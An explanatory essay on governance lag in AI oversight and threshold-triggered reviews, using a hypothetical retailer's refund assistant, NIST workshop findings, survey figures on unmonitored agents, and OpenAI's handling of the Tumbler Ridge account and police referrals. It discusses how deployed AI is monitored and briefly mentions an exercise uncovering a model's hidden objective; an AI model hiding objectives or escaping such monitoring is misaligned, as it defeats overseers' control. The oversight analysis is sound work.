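# Governance lag in AI oversight and reviews triggered by risk thresholds

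## What is governance lag, and what is a threshold-triggered review?

Governance lag is the time between a change in an AI system, or in how people use it, and the point when the rules and checks in force account for that change. Organisations that deploy AI create some of this lag by updating their systems more often than their rules. Legislatures and regulators can add years. A threshold-triggered review is a way to shorten the lag. The organisation picks a measurable sign of risk, sets in advance the value at which it will act, and reports every crossing of that value to a named person with the power to change or stop the system.

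In a hypothetical example, an online retailer runs a customer-service assistant on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Developers change the assistant every week, for instance by giving it new instructions, a newer model, or access to another database. A committee reviews the rules for the assistant every quarter. A change released the day after a committee meeting therefore runs for almost thirteen weeks before anyone is due to check it against the rules. The average change waits about six and a half weeks. Any time the committee then needs to agree on new wording adds to this delay.

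The written rules are the retailer's policy on what the assistant may do, who may use it and how staff check it. The January policy allows the assistant to answer questions about orders, forbids it from asking for card numbers, and requires staff to read 100 conversations a week. Enforcement is what the retailer's checks, blocks and reviews do in practice. It includes a filter that blocks card numbers and the conversations staff actually read, even in weeks when they read only 30.

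In week three the developers connect the assistant to the payment system so that it can issue refunds of up to $50. The retailer now risks refunding goods that nobody sent back. A monitoring signal is any observation of the deployed system that may bear on such a risk, such as a log entry for a refund with no matching return, a customer's complaint, or a flag from software that scans conversations. Staff or software use these signals to compute a risk metric, which is a number that tracks one kind of risk. Here the metric is the share of each day's refunds that have no return record, usually about 0.5 percent.

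The retailer sets a threshold of 2 percent, and a stated action is due when the metric passes it. A day at 2.3 percent is a threshold breach. The breach sends an alert to the accountable reviewer, a named person or body that has authority to act and must answer by a deadline. At the retailer, this is the head of customer operations, who has one working day to answer and may switch off refunds without asking anyone. A threshold can also be a described condition, such as "any release that gives the assistant a new tool".

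### Three delays that look alike

People complain of "lag" in at least three situations, and the repairs differ.

From week three until the committee acts, the retailer's rules are written for an assistant that only talks, even though the assistant can now issue refunds. Staff could follow the whole policy without checking anything about refunds. This is a simple example of governance lag, which lasts until someone revises both the rules and the checks.

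The unread conversations are a different problem. The policy requires staff to read 100 a week, but they read 30, perhaps because the team has lost two people. The rule suits the system well, but staff aren't following it, so rewriting it would only lower the requirement to what they already do.

Now suppose the policy is current and staff comply with it, but a faulty release in week five leads the assistant to accept "I posted it yesterday" as proof of a return. The first alert comes twelve days after losses start. Those twelve days are the time to detection, which runs from the start of a problem to its first alert. The time to decision runs from that alert to the reviewer's decision. Either can be long even when an organisation's rules are up to date.

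The delays lengthen one another. A policy written before the refund tool was added has no refund metric, so the faulty release goes unnoticed for longer. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, makes a related division for robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body, focusing on governments and labour markets. "Observational lag" is the wait until deployment and its effects on work become reliably visible, "institutional lag" is the wait from a verified signal to a substantive response, and "distributive lag" is the wait until help reaches the workers and regions affected. The article is a forward-looking argument, and Liu concedes that there is still little direct data on such machines.

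Two of its points still apply to the retailer. First, Liu counts a response as ending the lag only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count, so a committee minute noting "concerns about refunds" would not end the retailer's lag. Second, Liu warns that a sector can respond quickly to the deployments it knows about and still lag badly if reporting covers only a small share of all deployments. Similarly, a retailer that answers every refund alert within an hour may receive no signals from conversations in Polish.

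### Where the idea comes from

The general idea dates from 1922, when William Ogburn, an American sociologist, proposed the hypothesis of cultural lag in *Social Change*. He argued that the parts of a culture change at different rates. Material conditions such as machines, buildings and raw materials tend to change first, and the customs, laws and institutions that fit them follow after a period of "maladjustment". One of his examples was American forestry. Unrestrained cutting suited a small population with plenty of timber, but it continued long after population and industry had grown. Ogburn thought that large-scale conservation should have begun around 1875, but he dated the movement to no earlier than 1904, so he estimated a lag of at least a quarter of a century.

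Ogburn admitted that both ends of that interval were hard to fix. The start is harder, because it depends on when people *should* have acted. C. Wright Mills, another sociologist, objected in 1959 that claims of cultural lag present value judgements as statements about a sequence in time. The objection has force for AI too. The retailer's lag starts in week three because someone judges that refunds need a rule, and nobody measures a lag for the new greeting that ships in the same release. Governance lag can be measured only after someone decides which changes matter, which is one reason to write that decision down in advance.

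Ogburn also allowed that people might conceivably work out the adaptation before the material change arrives, though this would take a very high degree of planning and prediction. Setting a threshold takes less, because the retailer only has to decide what it will do if the number moves, not predict what will go wrong with refunds.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a harder problem than slowness. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic processes.

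Acting sooner is not a simple fix for governance lag, because it means acting on less knowledge. In week three the retailer could easily withhold the refund tool, but it has no refund data to inform the decision. A year later it has the data, but withdrawing the tool is harder because it has closed half its call centre.

Collingridge was writing about whole technologies and who gets to steer them, and his book offers more than the dilemma. Genus and Stirling find that later writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of the book. In their reading, his remedies go well beyond monitoring and the search for error. The remedies include keeping options open, choosing technologies whose performance tolerates mistakes, and managing entrenchment. Threshold-triggered reviews supply the monitoring and little else. An alert is of little use to a reviewer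 if the organization depends too heavily on its systems to switch any of them off. If the retailer keeps enough telephone staff to do without automated refunds for a week, it has preserved an option in Collingridge's sense.

Governance lag in law is called the "pacing problem". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects the work of a "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University on nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information technology and other fields. The US Office of Technology Assessment had already written in 1986 that technological change was outpacing the legal structure. In the book's chapter on law, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant argues that technology is speeding up while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down, which leaves some problems under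 obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

Marchant attributes governance lag both to slow institutions and to lawmakers who often write rules as though circumstances won't change. The ozone provisions of the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act are a clear example of the second cause. Congress imposed heavier duties on states the further they exceeded the ozone standard then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. According to Marchant's chapter, the agency changed both the level and the form of the standard in 1997. The graded duties no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. A clause anticipating the revision would have prevented the problem, whereas a faster legislature would only have fixed it sooner.

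The chapter gives better evidence that technology is accelerating than that law is failing to keep up. It documents acceleration with counts of transistors, patents and gene sequences, but its evidence about law is largely individual cases, some of which Marchant calls anecdotal. Marchant also acknowledges disputes over how far rulemaking has slowed and why. Some scholars reject outright the idea that law lags behind technology. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, told the Law and Society Association that law helps to build and guide technology, and that companies use law to advance their own designs and profits. Waldman also regards the pacing problem as an excuse for minimal regulation.

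That objection is a good corrective to any suggestion that lag is inevitable. The retailer's thirteen weeks are not fixed, since the same company sets the release and review schedules and could change either. But the delay is real however the schedules were set, because the assistant pays refunds for weeks under rules that do not mention them.

### From signal to revised rule

A triggered review closes that gap by running in a loop. Software calculates the daily refund metric from signals the assistant leaves as it works. On the day the metric passes 2 percent, an alert goes to the head of customer operations, who reads a sample of the refunds and decides by the next working day whether to leave the tool alone, lower the $50 limit or switch refunds off. The committee then revises the policy, for example by requiring a return record before any payment, and the developers build that check into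 the assistant. Without these changes to the policy and the assistant, the retailer would have stopped one incident without reducing its governance lag.

Some designs put an automatic step before the human one. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a rise in toxic output past a threshold automatically blocks the system and restores the last sound version. A safety lead then signs off on the fix and the new test results. This order makes sense where harm could build up overnight. Liu sketches a slower trigger for public authorities, in which a review of warehouse robots might begin when their operating hours rise by more than 20 percent within a year while worker hours in the affected tasks fall by more than 10 percent. Liu's figures are illustrative and have not been empirically validated.

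### Review by calendar

A calendar review starts on a set date, regardless of what has happened since the last one, so the retailer's committee would not consider week five's faulty release until week thirteen. With the refund metric, the head of customer operations would learn of it on the day the threshold was breached. The described condition is even better at catching outdated rules, because "any release that gives the assistant a new tool" would trigger a review in week three, before the first bad refund.

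But triggers cover only what somebody thought to measure or describe. If the assistant starts giving customers dangerous advice on mixing cleaning products, the refund metric will not change. The seventy conversations that staff leave unread each week will not raise an alert either, unless the retailer also tracks how much checking its staff do. A scheduled review is a chance to look for such problems and to ask whether the thresholds still suit the system.

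Recent guidance combines scheduled and event-triggered reviews. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes a hospital example in which senior clinicians and safety teams watch for clusters of overridden AI results, near-miss reports and unusual processing times. They meet weekly or monthly, and also after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a software update. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends choosing between real-time, periodic and event-triggered monitoring according to risk, and recalibrating thresholds on a regular schedule and after major system changes. In practice, however, organisations apply post-deployment monitoring inconsistently and have rarely standardised it, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

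The main drawback of triggered reviews is alert fatigue, the decline in reviewers' attention and accuracy when they receive many alerts, most of them false or unimportant. Suppose the retailer lowers its threshold from 2 percent to 0.6 percent as a precaution. The metric normally sits near 0.5 percent, so ordinary variation now produces a breach every few days. The head of customer operations opens the first dozen alerts and finds only parcels that the warehouse scanned late. When a real fault later triggers an alert that looks like the others, the reviewer may close it unread.

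## Why do rules and enforcement drift apart as systems change?

Some of the drift comes from the difference in schedules. The retailer's developers change the assistant every 7 days, but its committee reviews the rules every 90 days, so a change waits an average of 45 days for a review. If it then takes another 30 days to settle the wording of a new rule, build the check and brief the staff, the average change waits 75 days for a rule that covers it, and a change released just after a review waits 120 days.

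If R is the interval between reviews and A is the time it takes to apply a rule, the average wait is R/2 + A and the longest is R + A. The pace of releases determines how many changes accumulate during the wait, but doesn't affect its length. On the day a new rule takes effect, it fits the assistant as it was at the review 30 days earlier, about 4 changes ago. The rule stays in force for another 90 days, and by the end it is about 17 changes out of date. If the developers released daily, the rule would be 30 changes out of date when it took effect and 120 by the end.

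| Schedule | Average wait | Longest wait | Weekly changes behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every 90 days, 30 days to apply | 75 days | 120 days | 4 to 17 |
| Review every 90 days, 15 days to apply | 60 days | 105 days | 2 to 15 |
| Review every 45 days, 30 days to apply | 52.5 days | 75 days | 4 to 11 |
| Review every 7 days, 30 days to apply | 33.5 days | 37 days | 4 to 5 |

Weekly reviews would require about thirteen times as many meetings, and the average change would still wait more than a month. Nearly all of that time would be spent waiting for someone to apply the rule.

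These calculations also assume that the committee notices every change at the first meeting after it. If the committee has only a 50% chance of noticing a given change at each meeting, it misses each change at one meeting on average, and the average wait grows from 75 days to 165. More meetings would not fix most of the reasons committees miss changes.

### Changes that start no review

Much of the recent evidence on why rules and enforcement drift apart comes from practitioners. Rao, Keller and colleagues collected it in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts from companies and universities.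 The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and finding the rest through citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the attendees' remarks into themes. This method shows which difficulties practitioners raise, but not how common or serious each one is. The attendees probably also take monitoring more seriously than most people.

Attendees said they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. Before turning on a new feature in an AI product they already used, they wanted to confirm that they could monitor it and that it fitted their policy. Others asked how to keep technical and policy documents up to date with the system.

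A silent model update is the hardest case. The retailer rents its language model from a vendor, and the vendor replaces it with a newer one under the same name. The retailer hasn't released anything, so no release checklist opens, yet the new model might be more willing to take a customer's word about a return. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, warns in *State of AI Engineering* that a change of model, instructions or retrieved documents can shift failure rates without an obvious change in the code. Omar Khawaja, a security executive at the data company Databricks, says in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* that existing security controls assume that assets stay the same, while AI components change constantly throughout the supply chain.

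New tools are easier to catch because somebody has to connect them, and the retailer's condition about "any release that gives the assistant a new tool" would cover them. But an approved tool can also gain capabilities. If the warehouse team extends the order lookup to return the customer's home address as well as the delivery date, the assistant can disclose addresses even though it has no new tool.

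People can start using a system in new ways without a new release. For example, customers who came to ask about parcels might start asking whether a car seat is safe for a premature baby. One attendee at the NIST workshops pointed out that the stakes depend on who is actually using a system, and gave children, elder care and doctors as examples. Employees also create new uses, for instance when they take work questions to AI services on their personal accounts. Their employer may then have an up-to-date policy for the approved tool but not know that staff are using other services.

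### Definitions written for an older system

Suppose the January policy defines an incident as "a wrong or offensive answer". A refund for goods that nobody returned doesn't fit that definition, so staff can apply it faithfully all quarter and still report zero incidents. The committee then holds its calendar review without learning about the refunds, because the definition is out of date.

The wider field also lacks settled definitions. Rao and colleagues cite work describing "AI incident" as a recent term without a clear definition, and they note that each public incident database uses its own criteria. They also quote a prediction that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. The arrival of agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, has given that forecast some support. Help Net Security reports on a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium,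 which promotes a security standard for agents. According to that account, two widely used frameworks, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO 42001, provide risk committees and documentation requirements but not the specific technical controls that agents need. One such control is a check on the values an agent passes to a tool, which for the retailer would stop a $50 refund from becoming a $5,000 one.

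### What the developer knows and what the deployer knows

Even an attentive committee may lack half the facts. For example, the vendor's tests might show that its newer model defers more readily to what users claim, but the vendor doesn't know that the retailer has connected the model to a payment system. The retailer knows about the payments but hasn't learned of the change in deference. Each fact looks harmless on its own, and someone has to put the two together to see the risk.

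Rao and colleagues found this complaint in both the workshops and the literature. According to a transparency study they cite, developers do not know how customers use their models unless the deployer monitors that use or passes on what its own customers report. Workshop attendees also said they could not see what outside applications do with their data. Some obstacles to sharing are legal. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and a vendor's privacy promises to business customers may also rule out sharing. Other obstacles come from companies' own interests, and attendees mentioned proprietary information and a lack of incentives to report incidents.

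In one exercise that Rao and colleagues describe, several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. A deployer normally lacks that access too. The retailer could ask for a contract term requiring the vendor to announce model changes and known shifts in behaviour. Updates that would otherwise go unannounced could then at least trigger a review, though a small customer may not have the leverage to get such a term.

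### Pressure to ship

A check takes work to build, and its benefits are harder to show than those of the tool it monitors. The refund tool starts saving call-centre time on its first day, and the person who proposed it can show the saving. The refund metric takes a developer a week or two to build and produces nothing visible unless something goes wrong.

Attendees at the NIST workshops described a similar imbalance at a larger scale. Some spoke of a "move fast and break things" attitude even in high-consequence domains. Another observed that nobody has a reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Attendees also said that makers and deployers have few requirements or incentives of any kind to worry about harm to people.

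Cost came up repeatedly. Comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially for long agent tasks, and involving a person adds to the cost. Qualified staff are hard to hire, and one attendee warned that an organisation without enough of them risks "blind spots and overconfidence". Rao and colleagues also cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by deploying a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep an agent's behaviour open to inspection.

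Some of the friction comes from compliance rather than commerce. One attendee complained that compliance had become so burdensome that months could pass before an organisation approved a study exempt from human-subjects rules. This delay corresponds to a larger A in the notation above. An organisation that responds to lag by adding approval steps may slow the research that would have shown it which rules to change.

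Survey results from Monte Carlo, which sells software for monitoring data and AI, associate shared accountability with slower, more deliberate deployment and substantially lower rates of operational problems. The association does not establish a cause, since careful firms may both share accountability and have fewer problems anyway. Although its results favour slower deployment, Monte Carlo declines to recommend it, arguing that organisations that pause while others ship face consequences of their own.

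### When practice moves and the rule stays put

So far, this section has described systems that change while their rules stay the same. People's practice can also drift away from an unchanged rule, and the best explanations of how this happens come from research on accidents.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan compares NASA's two space shuttle losses. *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket, and *Columbia* broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam had struck its wing at launch. Engineers had known about both kinds of damage for years. Technical experts repeatedly reclassified departures from expected performance as acceptable until flying with them was normal, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

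Vaughan explains why this seemed reasonable at the time. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Other signals were weak, because they came from circumstances so unusual that a repeat looked unlikely. Eventually the signals became routine, and a familiar pattern of damage started to look like evidence that the machine was working as predicted. Each decision to accept the damage then became part of the basis for the next assessment. None of this required anyone to break a rule. Staff followed the procedures closely, and doing so persuaded them that they had done everything possible for safety.

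Two further conditions kept the drift going. Vaughan calls the first a culture of production, in which schedules and budgets did not allow thorough analysis of ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed able to withstand. NASA did stop flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. The second is structural secrecy, meaning that the organisation's structure obscured how serious a problem was from the people responsible for oversight. The formal review before each launch had four tiers and was open to all, but its members depended on the project engineers for information, so they ratified the engineers' judgement. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently.

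NASA's reforms after *Challenger* suggest that measurement alone will not close the gap between rules and enforcement. The agency began recording all anomalies and analysing trends. But the new safety office did not get the direct authority that the investigating commission had recommended, and the safety offices at NASA's centres were still funded by the activities they oversaw. The pattern repeated seventeen years later with the loss of *Columbia*.

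Vaughan's evidence comes from only two disasters in one agency, and she did not study in comparable depth the harmless anomalies that engineers were right to accept. The board that investigated *Columbia* endorsed her account, but she worked on its staff, so the endorsement is not an independent test.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, described a quieter process after studying how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. He called it "practical drift", which his publisher, Princeton University Press, quotes as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Workers improvise when they meet a situation the procedure doesn't cover, or they find a shortcut that saves effort. No accident follows, and repetition makes the new way legitimate. The retailer's unread conversations fit this pattern.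 Nothing bad happens in the first short-staffed week, and after a month the team is used to reading 30. Nobody at the retailer ever decides on that number, whereas people at NASA looked at the anomaly and formally accepted it.

Policy drift occurs when a rule stays the same and officials apply it as written, but its effect changes because circumstances do. The term comes from the political scientist Jacob Hacker's work in the early 2000s on the American welfare state. A minimum wage fixed in dollars is a standard example, since inflation cuts its value every year that legislators leave it alone. In Hacker's account, drift is also political, because people who like its direction can block updates to the rule instead of having to win a vote to weaken it.

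The three ideas apply to different parts of AI oversight. Software does not get tired or take shortcuts, so practical drift mainly affects the work that people do, such as reading conversations and answering alerts. Automated checks are prone to policy drift. After the shop starts accepting bank transfers, the retailer's filter will still block every card number, but it will miss the account numbers that customers type in instead. Hacker's political point also applies, because a manager whose results depend on the refund tool can preserve the old rules just by keeping refunds off the committee's agenda.

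Normalisation of deviance needs some adjustment when applied to AI assistants. *Challenger* was lost after only 24 successful shuttle launches, so engineers had to reason from a small number of safe returns. An assistant may handle thousands of conversations a day, and the retailer can measure its fault rate directly, which ought to make sliding standards easier to notice. But the assistant changes faster than the shuttle did, and a harmless history is weaker evidence for a system that keeps changing. If the head of customer operations investigates a day with a 2.3 percent fault rate in March, finds only late warehouse scans, and therefore relaxes about 2.6 percent in June, she is relying on a finding about an assistant that has since changed a dozen times. Structural secrecy probably carries over best, because the retailer depends on an outside vendor, while NASA's reviewers at least worked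 for the same agency as the engineers they depended on.

### How much of the enforcement happens?

It is hard to say how far enforcement falls short across companies. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose an automated enforcement system that nobody has yet built. To show the need for it, they write that companies actively monitor only 47.1 percent of their deployed AI agents, but later give 47.1 percent as the share that *lacks* active monitoring. They credit the number to a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Token Security, a vendor. They add that organisations in the survey report 82 percent confidence in governing their agents.

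The Cloud Security Alliance's (2026) announcement reports that 82 percent of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and that 68 percent, not 82, reported high confidence in their visibility. The announcement does not contain the 47.1 percent figure.

The 47.1 percent figure seems to come from Gravitee (2026), a company that sells software for managing agents. According to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue*, the polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 IT executives and practitioners in December 2025. Sources disagree about what the figure measures. Gravitee's press release gives 47 percent as the share of agents that firms do *not* monitor or secure, and IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) repeats that. CSO Online reported that more than half go unmonitored, and quoted a security executive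 who cited the survey's figure as 53 percent and thought the true share was higher. A blogger who read Gravitee's full report, t49qnsx7qt-kpanks, gives 47.1 percent as the share that companies *do* monitor or secure, in *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*. The last two accounts agree, since 47 percent monitored leaves 53 percent unmonitored, so the press release may have reversed the result.

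Gravitee's headline of 1.5 million agents "at risk of going rogue" depends on that reading. The company multiplied a mean of 36.9 agents per firm by roughly 85,000 large firms in the United States and Britain to get about 3.1 million agents, then took 47 percent of that. Using 53 percent would give about 1.7 million. Neither total is reliable, because the percentage is an average across firms, in which a firm with 5 agents counts as much as a firm with 500. Respondents also can't report on agents they don't know they have.

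Two other coverage figures in *Governing at Machine Speed* have a similar problem. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi write that 38 percent of organisations monitor AI traffic from end to end and 17 percent monitor exchanges between agents, and they attribute both figures to the AIUC-1 briefing. The Help Net Security article they cite contains neither number. It does report that only 21 percent of executives had complete visibility into what their agents may do, which tools they use or what data they reach. Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) also gives a figure of 21 percent, but for companies that keep a complete and current inventory of their agents. Akto sells agent security and surveyed a little over 100 security leaders.

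This tracing supports no exact figure for the share of agents that are unmonitored. The Cloud Security Alliance's finding about unknown agents is somewhat more reliable, because respondents reported an event rather than estimating a proportion. The finding comes from an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Forty-one percent of respondents had found unknown agents more than once. The agents turned up most often in internal scripts and automation, and 40 percent of respondents mentioned ordinary business software with built-in automation. New uses can begin in these places without anyone releasing a product, so the result fits the account of changes that trigger no review.

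In the same survey, 38 percent of respondents reported requiring human approval when an agent exceeds its scope, 24 percent log the event, and only 11 percent block the action automatically. If these figures are roughly right, most enforcement still depends on people, which leaves plenty of room for practical drift.

### When lag is tolerable

Some lag may be worth having, and there are respectable arguments for leaving rules alone while a system changes.

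A well-drafted broad rule can outlast the technology it was written for. "Never pay out money without evidence that we owe it" would have covered the refund tool from its first day, even if the rule was written with only human cashiers in mind. Broad rules work very well against outdated definitions, but they do much less about the other causes of drift. They move the lag from the policy to the checks that apply it, because someone still has to notice that the assistant can now pay people, and someone has to decide whether "I posted it yesterday" counts as evidence.

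Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies compare incident rates under technically specific frameworks with those under broader ones. Koyejo favours specific frameworks by analogy with multi-factor login, where concrete, auditable controls reduced breaches in ways that high-level commitments could not. The analogy is suggestive at best, and Koyejo co-founded a company that applies such controls.

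Waiting also yields information, which is the favorable half of Collingridge's dilemma. Suppose the retailer pays 200 refunds a day and 0.5 percent of them lack a return record. After one week it has seen about 7 such cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1 percent. After 90 days it has seen about 90, and the range narrows to 0.4 to 0.6 percent. A committee that fixed its rule in the first week could easily have set it too high or too low.

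That calculation assumes that someone is keeping count. A company learns nothing by waiting if it does not monitor the agent or if the vendor holds the relevant facts. The calculation also treats the assistant as the same system for all 90 days, although developers have changed it about thirteen times. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) make this objection more generally in *The Moral Check*, arguing that the underlying models have gone through several generations by the time anyone formally identifies a failure. They conclude that organisations should install checks before release. The objection also supports a weaker conclusion, that waiting is most useful for features that stay stable and for harms that can be undone, such as a month of bad refunds by the retailer but not the leak of a customer's address.

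Finally, some lag is deliberate, and often sensible. Staff need rules to stay the same long enough to learn them, and committee time is limited. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, recommends sorting agents by risk, with continuous testing and stricter reviews for those that can reach sensitive data or live systems, and standard controls and periodic sampling for the rest. An organisation that does this accepts lag in overseeing the lower-risk agents so that it can focus on the riskier ones.

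Whether a lag is a choice depends on who allowed it and what they knew. Hacker's account of drift is a reason for caution, since people who gain from an outdated rule can describe their resistance to changing it as patience. The retailer could guard against this by recording, with a name and a date, its decision that changes of wording can wait for the quarterly meeting but anything that moves money cannot. It can't make such a decision about the vendor's overnight model update, because nobody at the retailer knows the update happened.

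## What happened when warning signs came before action?

Unlike the retailer with its overnight model update, the companies in several cases from 2025 and 2026 were warned, but they were slow to respond adequately.

### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had closed the attacker's account about eight months earlier. The company's vice president of global policy described these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026).

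The first signal came in June 2025, when an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the case warranted a report to the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account. The rule for police reports required signs of "credible and imminent planning". The reviewers found none in what they could see, so OpenAI did not contact the police.

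O'Leary does not say who made that decision or how long it took. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some wanted managers to alert Canadian police. If that is right, many employees knew about the warning but disagreed about how to respond.

After the ban, the person opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users missed. The company found the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then passed it to the police. O'Leary doesn't describe what the second account contained, so it may or may not have held a clearer warning. Either way, OpenAI lost track of a user it already had reason to worry about when it closed the first account.

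By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its rule for reporting accounts. It had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement several months earlier, and its criteria now allowed for users who may never type out the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the newer criteria, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

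OpenAI must have started revising the rule before the attack, since "several months" cannot fit into sixteen days. It had begun to close its governance lag, but the June decision stood. O'Leary doesn't mention reviewing earlier bans under the new criteria. She also credits "continued learnings" for the change, so it is unclear how far the revision had got by 10 February. Still, an organisation that relaxes its reporting criteria needs to decide what to do about recent cases that fell just short of the old ones. Rereading every ban might be impractical, but the list of bans where reviewers had seriously considered a police report would be much shorter.

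O'Leary promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point distressed users to local helplines, get better at spotting banned users who return, and periodically assess the thresholds in its automated detection of violent activity. Assessing those thresholds would not have changed what happened in June 2025, when automated detection worked and the outcome depended on the criterion human reviewers applied. Better detection of returning users would be directly relevant to the second account.

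The June decision may look worse in hindsight than it did at the time. O'Leary doesn't say how many other troubling accounts reached the same stage and led to nothing. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was careless or a reasonable one under a rule that very rarely fails. Nor can anyone know whether a police report would have prevented the attack. Families of the victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

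### More than 200 police referrals

OpenAI publicly described the revised process two months after the letter, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Under this process, automated tools scan content and behaviour, and trained staff read each flagged conversation in context before dismissing it, banning the user or escalating it. A smaller group of cases gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". According to Gizmodo's report of the company's earlier description, a reviewer who judged someone an imminent threat *could* report them. The newer wording commits OpenAI more firmly to notifying the police once it finds such a risk, though it is more flexible about the evidence needed for that finding.

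On 30 October 2026, OpenAI published the first figure for referrals to law enforcement. In a post listed on its *Safety* news page as *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, it stated that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of the year and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots.

OpenAI's 200-plus law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026 come to a little over two a day. O'Leary's letter mentions "hundreds of millions" of users. If that means 200 million, the minimum, 200 referrals would be one for every million users. Nobody knows how many users were planning violence, so we can't judge whether that is a lot. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists other missing information: which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, how many led to arrests or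 charges, and the total for any earlier quarter.

The missing baseline matters because OpenAI changed its criteria. If the figure for the same quarter of 2025 had been 50, the rise could reflect the looser rule, better detection, more users or more people planning violence, and a single total cannot separate these causes. Even a complete series of quarterly totals would omit the two most important measures of a warning system, its detection rate (the share of real problems that raise an alert) and its precision (the share of alerts that point to a real problem). Measuring the detection rate would require OpenAI to look for violent acts by users it never reported, and measuring the precision of its police referrals would require following up on what investigators found.

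OpenAI already publishes half-yearly counts of some other contacts with authorities. For January to June 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data, 146 other requests for content and 620 for non-content data such as account details. It also lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation. OpenAI could add a similar count of violence referrals.

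OpenAI has promised a broader report, called the Community Safety Report, every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It should include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but the company has not named the metrics. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, bans, automatically ended chats or the error rate of its age estimates.

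OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots with links to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer whom Brazilian police arrested and accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo's account of that report, OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. That puts the arrest around 20 June, so the referral behind it must have come before the quarter in which OpenAI counted 200 referrals.

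The farmer's lawyer denies that the client is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators had less context than OpenAI's own reviewers, who are supposed to read the surrounding conversation. Without the replies, investigators can't tell whether a message such as "Yes, tell me more" is about a crime novel or a real person's routine, or whether the user or the chatbot first brought up a violent detail.

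Wrong referrals do harm even when they are a small minority. If nine in ten of the 200 were well founded, about 20 people would still have been referred to police by mistake in one quarter, some perhaps in countries where that is dangerous. Everyone else loses some privacy too, since the system depends on software scanning conversations and staff reading some of them. OpenAI says reviewers have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules. It also lets people appeal against enforcement decisions such as bans, but its April description includes no comparable way to contest a referral.

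None of this shows that OpenAI should have kept its older, narrower rule. Missing a planned killing is far worse than investigating an innocent person once, and where to set the threshold depends on how one weighs the two errors. But the evidence OpenAI has published so far shows only that it is acting, without showing how accurate its decisions are.

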